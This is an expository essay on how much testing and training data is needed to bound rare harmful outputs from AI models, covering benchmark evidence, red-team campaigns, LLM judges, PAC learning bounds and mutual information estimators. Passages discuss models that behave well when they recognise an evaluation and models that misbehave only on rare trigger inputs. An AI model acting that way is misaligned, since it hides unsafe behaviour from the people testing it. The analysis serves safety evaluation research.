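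A model that meets the limit may still fail the test. If its true harm rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. For a 90% chance, its rate must be about 1/28 of the limit. A tester can allow for this by planning a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

A test with no harmful outputs also doesn't show how far below the upper limit the true rate lies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion. The interval's lower end stays at zero until a harmful output appears, which takes a very large sample if such outputs are rare. KL divergence has the opposite problem, since samples could give a lower limit on it but not always an upper one.

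Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a distribution over the harm rates they consider plausible before testing. When testing finds no failures, the estimated harm rate depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 clean tests, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected harm rate of about 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, gives about 1 in 2,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using whatever real information is available, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions. For example, a developer might know from a very large sample that an old model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and have a new model that passed 1,000 tests. If they compare the old model's rate with the new model's upper limit of 3 in 1,000, they will keep the old model even though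 the new one is probably safer.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

Instead of setting an upper limit, a tester may want to compare two specific hypotheses, such as an elevated harm rate and an acceptable one half as large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds between two such hypotheses within a given testing budget. For random tests, the result that argues most strongly for safety is a clean one. If the elevated rate is p₁ and the acceptable rate p₀, it multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

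[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. If the two rates are 0.001 and 0.0005, a clean result on 520 tests multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.77. A tester who began with even odds should still put the chance of the elevated rate at about 44%. Halving the odds would take 1,386 clean tests.

Benchmarks of this size give much stronger evidence about more frequent harms. When the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 138 clean tests halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate, and 458 reduce them tenfold. Excluding a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean tests, so a clean AdvBench result meets all three standards. Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Showing that one model is safer than another takes more tests. A tester needs about 3,700 tests of each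 model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

With a fixed testing budget, even a clean result is too weak as evidence about harms below a certain rate. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent tests, and requires a clean result to at least halve the odds of a given harm rate relative to half that rate. Only rates of about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher meet this requirement. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

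The position of this boundary depends on the assumptions. A budget of ten million tests would lower it to 1.4 in ten million. Comparing the elevated rate with zero, instead of with half its value, would lower it to 0.7 in 100,000. A stricter standard of evidence would raise it. Kaur bases the standard on how bad each mistake would be. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a tester who starts with even odds needs a hundredfold reduction in the odds that the system is unsafe. With 100,000 tests, that raises the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. The theorem establishes that the boundary is inversely proportional to the number of tests, but the figure of 100,000 tests is a judgement about cost, which automated testing can change.

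Kaur also finds that, for 520 tests, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the elevated rate is above 1.3 in 1,000. Once the elevated rate exceeds 2.7 in 1,000, however, a single failure also favours the acceptable rate. For instance, the tester would expect about five failures at an elevated rate of 1% and between two and three at an acceptable rate of 0.5%, so one failure and no failures both point to the lower rate. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the elevated rate is between 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

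The same formula applies to a red-team campaign, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful replies, if we replace the harm rates with the campaign's chances of success against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Random testing with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply to do the same. If the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds less than ninefold. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration, but they show that a failed campaign can be weak evidence that a model is acceptable even when such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models.

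For example, if a tester starts with even odds between models A and B, 5,000 clean random tests barely change those odds, while 5,000 clean tests on the dangerous chemical process reduce the chance of B to 0.7%. The targeted tests are more informative because the tester knows where B would fail. A tester who doesn't know this has to estimate the chance that the search would have found B's failures. Kaur recommends trying each procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, and the reference model may also be a poor guide if the model under test recognises evaluations and behaves better during them.

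### Related test cases

All these calculations assume independent tests, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts then carries about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats using this smaller number in the rule of three as a rough guide, and recommends modeling the correlation for a formal interval.

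Repeated replies to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and reported that four prompts produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that can produce such a reply. But users receive individual replies, and these figures don't give the harm rate per reply because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

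In a red-team campaign, an expert chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, so a hundred prompts count as one trial. A second independent trial would have to start over, with a different expert or random seed and no information shared between the two.

### Test inputs that differ from those in use

A test that finds no harm limits the harm rate only under the distribution the test cases came from. Extending the limit to real use requires an assumption that connects the two distributions, such as a bound on the density ratio. If no failing input is more than u times as probable in use as in testing, the harm rate in use is at most u times the rate in testing, and n test cases without harm give a limit of about 3u/n. With u = 100, three million such cases limit the harm rate to about one in 10,000 in use, compared with one in a million in testing. A small total variation distance is less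 helpful for rare harms, because even at a distance of 0.01 the harm rate in use could be one percentage point higher than in testing.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate people trying to cause harm. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

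The mismatch can also make a benchmark more informative than its size suggests. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 requests limits the failure rate on such requests to 0.57%. If only one message in a thousand is a harmful request, the benchmark represents those requests well, and other messages never lead to harm, the limit for all messages is about six in a million. A clean result on 520 messages drawn at random from real use would limit that rate only to 0.57%. The weakest assumption is that the benchmark is representative, because attackers look for wordings that work and can share them.

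In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) analyses the most unfavourable kind of mismatch between testing and use. The tester sees only inputs and outputs and must distinguish a safe model from one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. These triggers have probability ε in testing and a higher probability δ in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

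With probability (1 − ε)^m, a set of m random tests contains no trigger, and the results are then the same for both models. Any estimate of the harm rate must be wrong for at least one of them. If L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, Srivastava proves that the worse of the two average errors is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs but a tenth of the inputs in use, and the unsafe model always causes harm on them, so that L = 1. After 100,000 random tests, the average error for one of the models is still at least 2.3 percentage points. For a 95% chance of finding a trigger, the tester needs about 3/ε tests, by the rule of three.

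Srivastava proves another theorem for testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier results. In its worst case, the triggers are scattered over the inputs without any pattern, so each new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger however the tester chooses it, and m attempts find one with probability at most mε. But scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing, so the lower bound on the error is small, at (εL/4)(1 − mε).

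Both theorems concern models built to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. If failures cluster by topic, language or style, a tester who finds one can search similar inputs for more. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but leave open how well directed search works on the models developers train.

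### Errors in scoring

The number of tests in the table would be useless without a reliable way to score them. People cannot read three million replies, so developers often use another language model as a judge. If the judge flags a share d of harmful replies and a share f of harmless ones, a model with harm rate p has a flagged rate of

f + (d − f)p.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to test whether a harm rate is below a chosen threshold. It estimates d and f from a small set of human-labelled replies, then adjusts the threshold for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty in those estimates. The main simulation uses a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The paper cautions that its approximations may lose accuracy when failures are rare.

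When a harm is very rare, false positives far outnumber the harmful replies that a judge detects. Suppose the judge detects 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million tests of a model with a harm rate of one in a million, the judge will flag about 1,000 harmless replies and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. The tester would need about five billion tests to distinguish the flagged rate from 0.1% by two standard errors, even if they knew the false-positive rate exactly.

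Medical screening has the same difficulty. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test wrongly flags just one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of the people who test positive have the condition.

A second stage of review can remove most of this burden. If people check every flagged reply, they need to read only about 1,000 per million tests, and they can discard the false positives. The judge will still miss some harmful replies, but if it detects 90% of them, the number of clean tests needed to exclude a rate of one in a million rises only from 3 million to 3.3 million. This calculation depends on the judge's detection rate for the particular harm. A random set of 100 labelled replies would almost certainly contain no example of that harm, so the tester has to measure the detection rate on harmful replies that people have collected or written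 for the purpose. If the judge always misses a form of the harm that is absent from those examples, further tests will not reveal it.

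## Theorems on learning the right behaviour for rare inputs

It takes three million tests without a harmful result to exclude a harm rate of one in a million, but those tests apply to a finished system. Learning theory studies how many training examples a system needs to reach a rate that low. In the standard theorem, this number, like the number of tests, grows in proportion to one over the harm rate, so the theorem is the most natural basis for a minimum on safety training data. But its proof relies on many rare inputs whose correct answers are unrelated. When the answers are related, or when someone can choose the examples, the number needed can fall by several orders of magnitude.

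### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant proposed the usual framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. A learner sees m random inputs, each with its correct answer, and must work out the rule behind the answers. For example, the inputs might be requests and the answers "comply" or "refuse". The learner knows a family of rules that includes the true one. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines success as producing, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs. This must hold whichever rule in the family is true and whatever the distribution of inputs. If every wrong answer is a harmful reply, ε is an upper limit on the harm rate.

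The number of examples depends on how flexible the family is. A family shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers on them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the family shatters. Suppose a chatbot should refuse questions about a drug above some unknown dose. The family of possible thresholds has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the chatbot refuse at a low dose and comply at a higher one. A family that allows any combination of answers on 100 inputs has a VC dimension of at least 100.

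For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least

max { (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) }

examples, which is of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The ln(1/δ) term in the lower bound can be proved with just two rules that agree on a common input and disagree on a rare one, whose probability is just over ε. If none of the training examples contains the rare input, the learner's answer for it is wrong under one of the two rules. As in the rule of three, keeping the probability of never seeing the rare input below δ takes at least about ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or about 3/ε for δ = 0.05.

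Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989) proved the part of the lower bound that depends on d in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. They take d inputs that the family shatters, give one a probability of 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Because the family shatters these inputs, the answers on the rare ones can form any pattern, so a coin toss could decide each answer.

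Suppose the learner receives (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average, (d − 1)/4 of them are rare inputs, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that with probability above 7δ the sample contains at most half of the different rare inputs. For each rare input missing from the sample, half of the rules that fit the sample give one answer and half give the other. Averaged over these rules, the learner is therefore wrong on at least a quarter of the rare inputs, so its error rate is at least 2ε. Since the error rate cannot exceed 8ε, it must be above ε with probability greater than 1/7. Multiplying 7δ by 1/7 shows that, for at least one rule, the learner fails with probability greater than δ.

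With d = 1,001 and an ε of one in a million, the bound is 31 million examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not try hard to find the best constant, and a variant of their proof shows that bringing the average error down to one in a million takes at least 184 million examples.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives another proof, using mutual information. In this proof, d rare inputs share a total probability of 4ε, so a learner with an error rate of at most ε must answer at least three quarters of them correctly. To do this reliably, it needs a sample that contains about 0.13 nats of information per rare input about the correct answers. A random example provides at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and only if it is one of the rare inputs, which happens with probability 4ε. The learner therefore needs at least about d/(21ε) examples when δ is small.

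These lower bounds are tight up to a constant factor, because Hanneke constructs a learner that succeeds with on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. It takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. A learner needs more examples if no rule in the family is perfect, for instance because some labels are wrong. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the denominator then becomes ε², where ε is how far the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the family. For an excess of one in a million, this can multiply the number of examples by a million.

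All these figures are for the hardest rule in the family under the hardest distribution. A neural network that can fit any answers to a million inputs has a VC dimension of at least a million, so with ε equal to one in a million the lower bound is 31 billion examples. But the rule a developer wants the network to learn may be much easier to learn than the hardest one it can represent. The theorem gives no minimum for any individual rule, since a learner that starts with that rule needs no examples.

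### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

In the hard case, the learner's error comes from rare inputs that its sample has missed. The total probability of all inputs absent from the sample is called the missing mass. Its standard estimate, published in 1953 and based on work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of inputs seen exactly once divided by the sample size n. If a log of 1,000 dangerous requests contains 50 kinds that occur only once, then by this estimate about 5% of future dangerous requests will be of kinds not in the log.

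An outcome with probability p adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass, because it counts only if all n draws miss it. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n − 1), so after division by n it adds p(1 − p)^(n − 1) to the expected estimate. The two amounts are almost equal when p is small. Summed over all outcomes, their differences make the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

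The estimate's guaranteed accuracy is poor for very rare events. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case average squared error with n samples is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, and no estimator can bring the worst case below 0.25/n. With 100 million samples, the typical error could therefore be as large as 0.00008, which is 80 times the probability of a one-in-a-million event. The estimate can be much more accurate for particular distributions. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that it converges at nearly the best possible rate when the probabilities of the rarest outcomes fall off roughly as a power law.

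Even an exact figure would give only the total probability of the unseen outcomes. It wouldn't tell a developer what they are.

### A hundred kinds of danger

Suppose a system may meet 100 kinds of dangerous situation, each with a probability of one in 100 million, so together they make up one input in a million. Suppose also that one example of a kind is enough to learn how to handle it, but gives no clue to the right response to any other kind.

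After 100 million random cases, each kind has a 0.37 probability of not having appeared, so about 37 kinds remain unseen. About 37 others will have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate, applied to the dangerous kinds, gives roughly the correct missing mass of 0.37 in a million. If the system responds to unseen kinds at random and is wrong half the time, the data has reduced its harm rate only from 0.5 to 0.18 in a million. For a 95% chance of seeing every kind, the developer needs about 760 million random cases.

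If the developer can list the 100 kinds, though, they can cover them all with 100 cases by writing one example of each. If they can't list the kinds but have a filter that recognises danger in general, they must still collect 760 million cases, but they only need to label about 760 of them.

Now let one rule govern several kinds, so that an example of any one of them teaches the right response to the rest.

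| Independent rules behind the 100 kinds | Random cases for a 95% chance of an example of every rule | Dangerous cases among these | Chosen cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 760 million | 760 | 100 |
| 10 | 53 million | 53 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 million | 3 | 1 |

If every kind became ten times as rare, the developer would need ten times as many random cases but the same number of chosen cases. Rarity therefore determines how many random cases the developer needs for each rule. The number of independent rules sets a minimum on the number of examples, however the developer obtains them.

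The saving in the last row is available only to a learner that already treats the 100 kinds alike. A learner that considers all 2^100 patterns of answers possible would learn nothing about the other 99 kinds from one example. But if two of the kinds are exceptions to the rule, a learner that treats them all alike will get those two wrong, and examples of the other 98 won't reveal the error. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models generalise in this way.

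Inputs can also be related without having the same answer. Suppose 20 yes/no features describe a request, and a request is dangerous if certain features are present and certain others are absent. There are about a million combinations of features and about 3.5 billion possible rules (3^20), because under each rule a feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm), so the chance that at least one such rule does is at most 3^20 e^(−εm). This falls below 5% when m reaches about 25/ε. With that many examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. If the answers to the million combinations were unrelated, the PAC lower bound would be about 33,000/ε examples.

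If ε is one in a million, that is 25 million random examples instead of 33 billion. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that for rules of this form the number of random examples must grow in proportion to the number of features, so random sampling could not do much better. But a developer who has one dangerous request can change its features one at a time and label the 20 variants. Each change that makes the request harmless reveals a feature that matters, so 21 labels, including the original request's, determine the whole rule.

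### Choosing which inputs to label

In active learning, the learner chooses which labels to request, and sometimes the number it needs then barely depends on rarity. For example, suppose a chatbot should refuse questions about a drug above an unknown dose. With random labels, the learner needs about 3/ε of them for 95% confidence, or three million if ε is one in a million. An active learner can collect three million unlabelled questions, sort them by dose and request a label for the middle one. If the label is "refuse", the learner can infer that the questions about higher doses should be refused too, so it only has to search the lower half. Repeating this step finds the two neighbouring questions between which the answer changes after about 22 labels. The number of labels grows only with ln(1/ε), although the learner still needs the large pool of unlabelled questions.

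The advantage disappears if the harm is isolated. Suppose at most one narrow range of doses is dangerous, because of some unusual interaction. The doses might divide into nearly a million such ranges, each with a probability of just over one in a million. A label of "harmless" rules out only the range it comes from, so the learner may need nearly a million labels to conclude that no range is dangerous, which is of the order of 1/ε, as with random sampling. But if the learner already has one dangerous dose, perhaps from an incident report, it can locate both edges of the range with about 40 labels.

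### Asking for help before a mistake

PAC learning and active learning do not specially penalize mistakes made during training. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a system may also have to learn while in use, when one mistake can do irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of T steps, their system receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The system never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

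Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: if the system copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family with finite VC dimension and that the inputs are not too concentrated in any region. If an adversary can choose the inputs exactly, the family must instead meet the stricter condition of finite Littlestone dimension.

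Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and updates the weights after those queries. Before taking an action, it also queries the mentor if the mentor has never demonstrated that action on an input near the current one. The random queries limit how often the algorithm makes a mistake, and the queries about unfamiliar inputs limit how bad each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the share of steps with a query both tend to zero as T grows.

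However, the convergence can be very slow. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over T steps falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe an input. Over a billion steps, this gives a regret of 0.001 and questions on 3% of steps when n = 1, but a regret of 0.37 and questions on 61% of steps when n = 10. For systems with complex inputs, the theorem is therefore mainly a proof that learning without catastrophe is possible in principle.

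Plaut and colleagues also prove that a system can't reliably avoid catastrophe by asking on a vanishing share of steps if the mentor's policy can be anything consistent with local generalization. In the worst case, the regret of any such system tends to 1. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking about one section gives no information about the others. The number of sections is much smaller than T but much larger than the number of questions, so the system has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would always have avoided it. As in the hard case for PAC learning, the difficulty comes from a large number of unrelated facts. For a system with no mentor, Plaut and colleagues give only an informal argument, which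 is that any action it hasn't tried might be disastrous and it has no way to tell.

A minimum can remain even when the learner may choose every experiment. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards while keeping within safety limits. Their learner must find a policy whose total safety cost stays within a budget with a required probability. It can pick any state and action and ask a simulator for a random next state. They prove that in the worst case the number of such samples is at least of the order of

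SA/((1 − γ)ρ²),

plus a term for learning to earn rewards. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much later costs count. The margin ρ is the amount by which the chance of breaking the budget falls short of the permitted chance, under the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. Halving the margin quadruples the samples.

The factor SA appears because the result of each action in each state may be unrelated to all the others. The bound is for the worst case over all problems, including ones in which violations are common, so it does not show that meeting a limit of one violation in a million takes a trillion samples.

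### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument for a floor, concluding that nobody can make highly capable AI systems safe through machine learning. It begins with what Yao calls the enumeration paradox: developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule for good behaviour, but to teach a rule by example they need examples that mark its boundaries, and they can only produce those if they already know the full rule.

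Yao then argues that the tolerable failure rate falls towards zero as systems become more capable, because each failure can do more damage. At 1,000 decisions a second, a failure rate of one in a billion would mean a catastrophe every 11.6 days. Developers also cannot collect real examples of the most important cases, such as preventing a novel pandemic. Yao rejects the assumption that rare failures will stay rare, because a capable system with the wrong objective would search for the situations that its training missed. Yao therefore concludes that developers should plan for the worst case.

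Two of Yao's theorems concern data. One states that training a system to avoid a disaster of probability p takes more than 1/p independent real-world samples. The other uses PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the 1990s. In this theory, a prior P assigns probabilities to policies before training, and a posterior Q does so afterwards. Yao assumes that P gives the perfectly safe policies a total probability of zero and that every other policy has a catastrophic risk of at least ε_min, a positive number. According to Yao, the PAC-Bayes inequality requires KL(Q||P) to be finite when the dataset is finite. Q would then also give the safe policies a probability of zero, so the expected risk would be at least ε_min.

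The inequality does not require this. In one common form, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

risk ≤ average loss on n examples + √[ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ].

This upper bound on risk is infinite when KL(Q||P) is infinite, so it holds whatever the risk is. PAC-Bayes theory then gives no guarantee about the learner's policy, but the policy may still be safe.

A small example contradicts the theorem's conclusion. Suppose each policy multiplies its input by a number w, the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and only w = 1/2 is safe. One training example, with input 2 and output 1, determines w exactly. The learner's risk is then zero, although the prior gave w = 1/2 a probability of zero and KL(Q||P) is infinite. Any method that outputs a single set of real-valued weights has an infinite divergence from a continuous prior, whether or not those weights are safe.

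Yao's assumptions also conflict with one another. *The Alignment Trap* assumes elsewhere that risk varies continuously with a model's weights. If so, policies very close to a perfectly safe one have a risk very close to zero, and no positive ε_min exists.

The claim that safe policies have zero probability fails for a similar reason. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, then argues that a small change to the weights can always push it below the required level. But if a policy's margin is above that level, it stays above it under every sufficiently small change, so such policies fill a region of positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 linear policies drawn at random from a prior had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. The divergence of the prior restricted to safe policies from the full prior is then ln(1/0.00372), or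 5.6 nats.

A learner doesn't necessarily need much data to find a safe function when only a tiny fraction of functions are safe. Yao calculates that if only one function of ten yes/no inputs is safe, it is one of about 10^308 such functions. But ten yes/no inputs have only 1,024 combinations, so 1,024 labelled examples, one for each combination, identify the function.

Yao's theorem on verification concerns computing time rather than data. It states that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so no fast method works in every case unless P equals NP. For policies with m yes/no inputs, the proof covers only error tolerances below 2^(−m). This limit shrinks as m grows and is already below one in a billion when m is 30. The proof therefore doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a billion for systems with 30 or more inputs, although Yao argues that it does for sufficiently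 complex systems.

Later critics of alignment have used this theorem with some reservations. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) shares much of Yao's pessimism and cites the theorem, but notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. *The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts Yao's results but attributes the difficulty to targets that stay fixed after training, not to alignment itself. It leaves open whether a system that could revise its target would be easier to verify.

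Yao's 1/p theorem has a sounder basis, because it follows from the same reasoning as the outlier lemma. The PAC lower bound shows that learning many unrelated rules can take many more samples. But the theorem sets a minimum for training only if the system must see the disaster in a random sample to learn how to handle it. A developer may be able to write or simulate the case, and a rule learned from more common situations may cover it.

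These alternatives can work even though nobody can write out every case, because a learner doesn't need every case if the cases are related. With the 20 yes/no features, 21 chosen examples settled the answers to a million combinations. The enumeration paradox, which is meant to rule out these alternatives, applies fully when nobody has imagined the disaster, no filter would flag it as dangerous, and the right response is unrelated to anything else the system has learned. Random samples are then the only source of examples, and the developer needs on the order of 1/p of them.

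## Experiments with mutual information estimators

In the hardest cases for both learning and estimation, nothing in the sample indicates what is missing from it. Ordinary data may be easier to work with. Researchers have studied this question closely for mutual information, because they can generate data with a known true value and compare estimates against it.

### Three formulas

In the formulas below, P is the joint distribution of two variables x and y, and Q is the distribution they would have if they were independent. Real pairs are samples from P, and shuffling them so that each x is matched with the y from another pair gives samples from Q. Many estimators train a neural network, called the critic, to give high scores f(x, y) to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. A formula then turns the scores into an estimate.

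MINE (mutual information neural estimation) uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

average of f under P − ln(average of e^f under Q).

NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm:

average of f under P − average of e^(f − 1) under Q.

With exact averages, neither formula can exceed the mutual information, and both equal it when the critic's score is the logarithm of the density ratio (plus 1 for NWJ). With sample averages, both usually overestimate it, because most samples miss the very rare shuffled pairs that dominate the average of exponentials. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that MINE's estimate from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

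The MINE paper misapplied Hoeffding's inequality in claiming that the required sample grows only polynomially. The inequality gives the number of samples needed to estimate the average of a variable with a known range, and that number grows with the square of the range. According to McAllester and Stratos, the proof used the range of f where it needed the range of e^f, so the correct number grows exponentially with the range of f. If f runs from 0 to 10, e^f runs from 1 to about 22,000, and the correct number is nearly five million times as large for the same margin of error.

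InfoNCE, the formula behind contrastive predictive coding, avoids this problem by comparing pairs within a batch. For K real pairs, it is the average over i of

ln [ e^f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ].

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator as one of its K terms, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 64, the limit is 4.2 nats. Measuring 10 nats requires a batch of at least 22,000, and a critic that processes x and y together must then score 485 million pairs.

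The ceiling limits measurement more than learning. As Poole and colleagues note, the best critic for InfoNCE does not depend on the batch size, so a developer can train it on small batches and needs a large batch only to measure a high mutual information accurately.

### Variance with a perfect critic

A better critic would not cure MINE or NWJ. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, assume that the researcher already knows the true density ratio r = P/Q and only has to average it over n samples from Q. The true average is 1. They prove that the variance of the sample average is at least

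(e^KL(P||Q) − 1)/n.

The variance of r under Q is the average of r² under Q, minus 1. Since r = P/Q, that average equals the average of r under P. The average of ln r under P is the KL divergence, so by Jensen's inequality the average of r under P is at least e^KL. Dividing the variance of r by n gives the variance of the sample average, which is therefore at least (e^KL − 1)/n.

NWJ subtracts this sample average directly, so its variance is at least as large as the average's. MINE takes the logarithm first, and the same lower limit on variance holds as n grows. Song and Ermon note that a critic other than the true ratio can have lower variance, but the bound on mutual information is then looser.

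The limit is exact when r is constant wherever P has any probability, as when Q is the distribution of all inputs and P is the distribution of failing inputs. Otherwise, the true variance can be far above the limit.

Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 4 and 0. The density ratio at x is e^(4x − 8), and the KL divergence is 8 nats. The theorem gives a variance of at least e^8 − 1, or about 3,000, for a single draw from Q. The actual variance is e^16 − 1, or about 8.9 million. The gap is large because the logarithm of the ratio varies widely under P, with a standard deviation of 4 nats. A researcher would need about 890 million draws from Q to get a standard error of 0.1, compared with about 300,000 if the variance equaled the theorem's lower bound.

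Half of the average ratio under Q comes from draws above 4, which Q produces about three times in 100,000. In 97% of samples of 1,000, no draw exceeds 4, and the ratio averages 0.5 across those samples instead of 1. If the average under P is exact, NWJ then gives about 8.5 nats and MINE about 8.7. A single draw at 5, where the ratio is 163,000, would raise the sample average to about 163, lowering NWJ to −154 nats and MINE to 2.9.

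The researcher could not detect the problem from the sample variance either. Half of the average of r² comes from draws above 8, which Q produces less than once in 10^15 draws, so the variance of any practical sample will be far below the true variance of 8.9 million.

### Early experiments

Poole and colleagues tested these formulas on pairs of 20-dimensional normal variables, for which the correlation determines the mutual information. They also ran tests with the best possible critic, to separate the formulas' errors from those caused by a badly trained critic. With that critic, NWJ was right on average, but its variance was high when the mutual information was large and the batch was small. InfoNCE had low variance, but once it reached its ceiling, its error grew with the true value.

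They also built a compromise between the two, with a parameter α that raises the ceiling to ln(K/α). With a batch of 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling is 8.8 nats. This version gave the best estimates on a harder task, in which they mixed the components of y and cubed the results. None of their estimators had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

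Song and Ermon repeated the experiment with batches of 64, raising the true mutual information from 2 to 10 nats in steps of 2. On the normal data, the variance of NWJ rose from 0.06 at 2 nats to 1.36 at 6 nats. At 10 nats, InfoNCE had almost no variance but was still wrong by 5.9 nats.

The paper's remedy, SMILE, is MINE with a limit on how much any shuffled pair can contribute. It clips e^f in the second average to the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ. With τ = 1, SMILE's average error on the normal data was 0.03 nats when the true mutual information was 10 nats. Cubing y, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, raised the error to 2.2 nats.

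For the two normal distributions with means of 4 and 0, applying the limit to the true density ratio with τ = 5 cuts the variance of a single draw from 8.9 million to about 22. It also lowers the average from 1 to 0.32, because most of the average came from rare draws with very large ratios. SMILE would therefore converge to 9.1 nats even with unlimited data, above the true value of 8, so it is no longer a lower bound.

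### Consistency tests on images

Nobody knows the true mutual information between two photographs, so Song and Ermon proposed three properties that any estimate should have. It should be zero for independent variables, it should not increase when the data is processed, and it should be twice as large for two independent copies of a problem as for one.

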